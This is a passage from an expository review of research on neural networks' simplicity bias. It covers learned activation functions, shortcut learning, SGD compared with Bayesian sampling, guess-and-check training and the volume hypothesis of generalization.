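If the popular designs suit the popular tasks, other tasks may need a different bias. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for such biases on more than 20 datasets. The researchers represented the activation function as about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the current function, and an outer loop then adjusted the points to reduce the error on held-out data. Each round started from new random weights and a new split of the data, so that the result did not depend on one particular set of weights or split.

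On four standard image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the learned activation functions classified barely better than ReLU. The search arrived at a smooth curve much like GELU when it started from ReLU, and at a wavelike function that worked about as well when it started from a flat line. ReLU is therefore close to one good solution for image classification, but there is at least one other. The networks were small MLPs, so these results don't show that ReLU is the best choice in larger image models.

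The result changed when Teney and colleagues used the same images for a regression task, in which the network predicts a number instead of choosing a class. For a handwritten 7, the output had to be close to 7. The learned activation functions did clearly better than ReLU, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. The researchers measured complexity by adding up the changes in a network's output along straight lines between training examples.

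They also tried 16 tables of real-world data, a type of data on which decision trees often beat neural networks. In such tables, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly. Networks with learned activation functions closed the gap to the trees by producing sharper transitions. But the best level of complexity differed between tables, and on some, low complexity was best and ReLU did quite well.

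Another case is grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalizes to new examples. It typically occurs on small arithmetic tasks. On addition modulo 27, a network with a learned activation function reached high test accuracy about ten times faster than one with ReLU, and the delay essentially disappeared. A single function learned jointly on 22 such tasks scored an average of 61.5% on them, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. Some networks with learned functions later began to overfit, whereas ReLU networks did not overfit after generalizing.

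These experiments show that a different bias can work better, but they do not show that complexity alone accounts for the gain, because the search optimizes accuracy and, on one set of images, the learned functions beat ReLU at the same measured complexity. The results are also consistent with Louis's account of why networks generalize on average. Teney and colleagues consider the simplicity bias very effective on average and dispute only that it is best for every task.

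### Shortcuts

A simplicity bias can also cause shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a simple feature that predicts the labels in training but not in later data. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues placed a band of uniform colour beside each handwritten digit. In the training images, both the digit and the colour indicated the correct label, except that 3% of the images had a random colour. They then tested separately how much a network relied on each.

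With small prefactors, networks relied mostly on the colour. They recognized the digit best at intermediate values. Teney and colleagues later joined images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, either of which was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks used only the simpler MNIST half and did no better than chance on the other. An activation function learned for the CIFAR half shifted the networks towards that half, but with enough further training they returned to relying mainly on simple features.

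The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. For a model p and N examples, the expected length is

L(p) + N × (average bits per label under p),

where L(p) is the length of the model's own description. A simple shortcut has the smaller L(p), so it wins when data are scarce. If a better model takes 2,000 more bits to describe but saves half a bit per label, it wins from 4,000 examples onward.

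More data can also do harm. In one experiment, each image carried a colour, a digit and a complicated watermark, and the label depended on whether the digit was below or above 5. With more data, networks switched from using the colour, which was unreliable, to using the digit. When the watermark predicted the training labels better than the digit did, still more data led the networks to memorize the watermarks, which would be useless on other data. Across the settings tested, the predicted and observed points at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976.

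This agreement partly follows from how Marty and colleagues estimate L(p). They use how quickly a network learns the feature in question, so "simple" here means easy for that network to learn, not short in an independent language. Still, the formula explains how a fixed bias can lead to different solutions at different amounts of data, which preferred complexity alone does not. It has the same structure as the calculation by Louis's group, in which a prior favours simple functions and the evidence against them accumulates with each example.

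### Large image models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP, a family of OpenAI models trained to match images with text. They replaced ReLU with smoother functions in some of the models and rescaled layer normalization in others, then trained the models further and tested them on several kinds of image.

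A stronger bias, as they measure it, usually helped on images from new sources. In one model, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two newer versions rose from 90.7% to 92.1%. For photographs from wildlife cameras, the best setting was milder, and one model did best with a weaker bias than it started with.

The pattern mostly reversed under deliberate attacks, which use a model's gradients to find tiny changes to an image that cause mistakes. Under one common attack, the setting that was best for the CIFAR-10 images lowered the same model's accuracy from 41% to 27%.

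It is less certain that these changes concern simplicity in Louis's sense. Chang and colleagues measure how strongly a model responds to coarse features of an image compared with fine ones. *Neural Redshift* distinguishes the frequencies in an image from those of the function a network computes, because a simple function can depend on fine detail. Chang and colleagues also adapted the 2025 activation-function study's measure of how a model's output changes between images, but found no consistent trend in it as they altered the models. Their results show that different image tasks favour different settings, but are weaker evidence that the function's complexity is the cause.

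## Whether random weights explain trained networks

Teney and colleagues found that an architecture's bias often carries over from random-weight networks to trained ones. Louis's group goes further and claims that SGD finds each function about as often as it would turn up when randomly sampling weights that fit the training data. If so, gradient descent is mainly a fast way of reaching solutions that random sampling would also tend to find.

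### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

To test the claim, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared two probabilities for functions f that fit a training set S. P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that SGD, starting from random weights, ends at f. P_B(f|S) is the probability that a random-weight network computes f, given that it fits S. By Bayes' rule,

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S),

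where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit S. As P(S) is the same for all of them, they differ in P_B only because they differ in P(f).

The group estimated P_SGD by repeated training. In the main experiment, they trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units a million times to tell odd from even digits in 10,000 MNIST images. Each run stopped once the network classified every training image correctly, and the group recorded its labels for 100 test images. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to label those images.

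Random weights would almost never fit 10,000 images, so the group approximated P_B with a Gaussian process. The outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights follow a bell curve in many dimensions, and a formula gives the part of that distribution consistent with the training labels. The group drew a million labelings from that part.

SGD and the Gaussian process gave similar results, with average test errors of 1.88% and 1.61%. The 913 functions that both methods found made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. A function's probabilities under the two methods were typically within a factor of ten of each other, although the average function that fits the data has a probability of only about 10^−30. The group found similar correlations for convolutional networks, for an LSTM trained on film reviews and for several variants of SGD.

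Mingard and colleagues explain the match by the sizes of regions in weight space. If one function fills a vastly larger region than another, more starting points should lead to it. This explanation works only if the sizes differ enormously, and the match weakened when the bias was weaker. With 20% of the training labels randomized, SGD had an average error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process, and only 24.3% of the SGD runs produced a function that the Gaussian process also found.

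Training settings also affected the error. When the group used Adam, a variant of SGD, and increased the number of images per step from 32 to 512, average error rose from 1.13% to 2.67%. This change has no effect on P_B. The group regards such differences as second-order effects.

The approximation has two weaknesses. It is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and in the main experiment it treated the labels as the numbers −1 and 1 and favoured functions with outputs close to those values. A network that got every training label right, but only by a small margin, would therefore have little weight in the calculation. With cross-entropy loss, the group used a different approximation that required only correct labels, and the match was strong but less close.

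### Why guessing can work

Guess and check avoids both problems. This method draws random weights for an actual network repeatedly until the network classifies all the training data correctly. Yakir Berchenko (2024) and Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) explained why this procedure can generalize, as Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) recount in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*.

Suppose a random-weight network computes the target function with probability p. Such a network fits any correctly labelled training set, so guess and check needs about 1/p draws on average, or fewer if another function fits first. It therefore tries at most about 1/p functions. A function with an error rate above ε fits m random training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any of 1/p such functions fits is then at most e^(−εm)/p. Setting this equal to a permitted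 failure probability δ gives

ε = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With p = one in a million, m = 1,000 and 99% confidence, the bound is (13.8 + 4.6)/1,000, or about 1.8%. Allowing for runs that take longer than average raises it to about 2.1%.

The bound depends on the logarithm of p, so it can be useful even where guess and check would never finish. For p = 10^−100 and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 2.3%. It does not depend on the number of weights. Since p is the prior P(f) of the target function, a network biased towards simple functions gets a better guarantee on simple targets, but the guarantee is weak for any simple target that random weights rarely produce.

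### The dispute over small training sets

The argument shows that guess and check can generalize, but not that it generalizes as well as SGD. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) compared the two directly in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, and also tested pattern search, which improves the weights step by step without calculating gradients. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, on between 2 and 32 images. Both gradient-free methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

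Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that weights which generalize well take up most of the region of weight space that fits the training data. If this is right, networks generalize mainly because of their architecture, and SGD adds only a secondary bias.

Teney and colleagues reproduced the guess-and-check result using mean squared error instead of cross-entropy. Guess and check failed with their Fourier design, so they attribute the result to the parametrization, the way a network's weights determine its function, and consider the phrase "loss landscapes" slightly misleading.

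Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argued that the starting weights in Chiang's experiment put SGD at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights that large produce large outputs, so the loss is already low once the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradients are then tiny and SGD practically stops, leaving some training images close to the boundary between the classes.

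Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy from Chiang's starting weights, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. SGD reached 96.3% from the smaller starting weights used in practice. Smaller weights did not help guess and check, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change its predicted class.

They also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fit the training data perfectly, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case, so better solutions existed but filled only a small part of the space.

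A second objection is that Chiang and colleagues' finding about network width depends on how they corrected for the scale of the weights. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network by a large number lowers its loss without changing its classifications, so a fair comparison has to correct for scale. Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by the overall size of the weights in each layer. Among networks with similar corrected loss, guess and check seemed to improve with width. When Peleg and Hein divided instead by the steepest change in output that they found at any training or test image, guess and check got worse with width.

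Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy, which needs no correction. Wider networks were more accurate with SGD, but width made almost no difference with guess and check. Extra layers lowered accuracy with guess and check, and either lowered it or left it unchanged with SGD. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for such small training sets.

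These results count against the claim that SGD merely reproduces random sampling, because in the LeNet experiment guess and check made more than four times as many errors as properly initialized SGD. They count less against Louis's explanation of why networks generalize at all, since random-weight networks that fit 16 training examples still scored 82.8% on a task where chance is 50%.

There is no general theoretical rule for how width and depth affect guess and check. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorization, a simplified model in which a product of several matrices has to match a target matrix. They prove that guess and check generalizes worse as the matrices become wider, and describe this as the first case in which it is provably worse than gradient descent. They also prove that guess and check generalizes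 better with depth, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein observed in image networks.

### Evidence from larger training sets

Guess and check takes so many tries that these experiments were limited to a few dozen examples. A learner that labels images at random gets all of 32 two-class examples right about once in 4 billion tries, and all of 600 ten-class examples right once in 10^600 tries. Random-weight networks may do better than that, but for larger training sets researchers need another way to measure the volume of good and bad solutions.

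Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, used molecular simulation methods from physics to calculate how much of the weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. The logarithm of this volume is the entropy. On four tasks, networks in the largest regions generally had better test performance than networks that SGD found at the same training loss, which supports the volume hypothesis.

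The training sets were still small by ordinary standards, including 250 images from MNIST and 2,500 from CIFAR-10. The advantage faded in one type of network at a width of 1,000 units, and the 2026 journal version describes it as more pronounced in narrower networks.

Pakman and colleagues suggest that the amount of data explains why Yang's results differ from Peleg and Hein's. They tested this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, with 30, 300 and 600 training examples from ten classes. Every weight was either −1 or 1, so they could treat volume as a count of networks. Their base network had 75,958 weights. They also tested a deeper version with one more convolutional layer and a wider version with about twice as many weights.

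They estimated the counts with the Wang-Landau method, which wanders through the possible networks by flipping a few weights at a time:

1. It keeps an estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. All estimates start out equal.
2. It always accepts a move to a combination with a lower estimate, and accepts a move to one with a higher estimate only some of the time.
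3. After each step, it multiplies the estimate for the current combination by a fixed factor, which makes later visits less likely.
4. Once it has visited all combinations about equally often, it reduces the factor and continues with finer corrections.

The visits even out only when the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts. The method can therefore measure combinations that are far too rare for guess and check to find. The longest run took 645 hours.

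Pakman and colleagues looked for the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors. Picking one of these networks at random would almost always give an accuracy close to that value. The table compares it with the average accuracy of networks trained by full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step.

| Test accuracy (%), random sampling / gradient descent | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
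|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

In all six cases, the gap was much smaller at 600 examples than at 30. For the base network on MNIST, it fell from 30.2 points to 16.6 and then 13.5. With more data, the networks that fit also had more similar test accuracies.

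The gap narrowed mostly between 30 and 300 examples. For the deeper network on MNIST, it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 examples. The gap with small-batch SGD grew over the same range in three of the six cases, but by less than 1.2 points each time. Full-batch gradient descent still led by 5 to 14 points at 600 examples.

A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. The ratio of random sampling's errors to gradient descent's rose with more examples for all three networks on MNIST, but fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, for instance, the base network from random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as the one from gradient descent at 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many at 600. The experiment therefore does not show that random sampling would eventually match gradient descent.

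The amount of data also cannot fully explain why the earlier studies disagree. Yang and colleagues found an advantage for typical solutions with 250 MNIST images, whereas Pakman and colleagues found a deficit of 8 to 17 points with 300. One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues compared networks at the same low training loss, while Pakman and colleagues counted every network without training errors, including those that barely got the labels right.

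Binary weights may also affect the results. They make counting possible, but ordinary networks have continuous weights, and gradient descent needs a special procedure to train binary ones. Pakman and colleagues present the study as a way to isolate basic effects, not as a model of large-scale training. They found that wider networks usually did better under random sampling and that depth had mixed effects. These findings match neither Peleg and Hein's experiments nor Alexander's theorems. Pakman and colleagues attribute the difference from Peleg and Hein to the particular networks and datasets.

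### Volume and simplicity

Pakman and colleagues also question whether volume explains anything by itself. How well a set of weights generalizes depends on the target as well as the training data. Two targets can agree on every training example and differ elsewhere. The same networks then fit the training data and fill the same volumes for both targets, but those that generalize well for one may generalize badly for the other. Pakman and colleagues therefore argue that the volume hypothesis is either circular or ill-defined as a basic explanation.

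Simplicity bias does not have this problem, because P(f) is defined without reference to a target. If simple functions fill most of the volume and the target is simple, good solutions will fill most of the volume too. Pakman and colleagues therefore treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. This view agrees with Louis's account and with the failure of guess and check in Teney's Fourier network, but it does not settle how closely SGD's probability of finding a function matches that function's volume.

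Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, address that question with a different version of the hypothesis: apart from the loss, the relative volumes of neighbourhoods in weight space are the main factor determining which networks gradient descent produces. They start from one trained network and estimate the probability that random weights would fall in the surrounding region where the network's outputs stay nearly the same, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

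Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume of the region by moving away from the trained weights in random directions and recording how far they can go before the outputs change too much. A few rare directions can account for most of the volume, so simple sampling tends to underestimate it. They reduce this error by using gradient information to choose directions in which the region is likely to extend further.

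They found that overfitted networks occupied smaller regions than networks that generalized well, as the volume hypothesis predicts. The regions around language models shrank during training, which fits the idea that the models were learning more complex functions. Both results link volume to what a network has learned, but neither shows that gradient descent finds networks with probability proportional to their volume. The estimates also cover only the region around one set of weights, whereas P(f) adds up all the regions that compute the same function.
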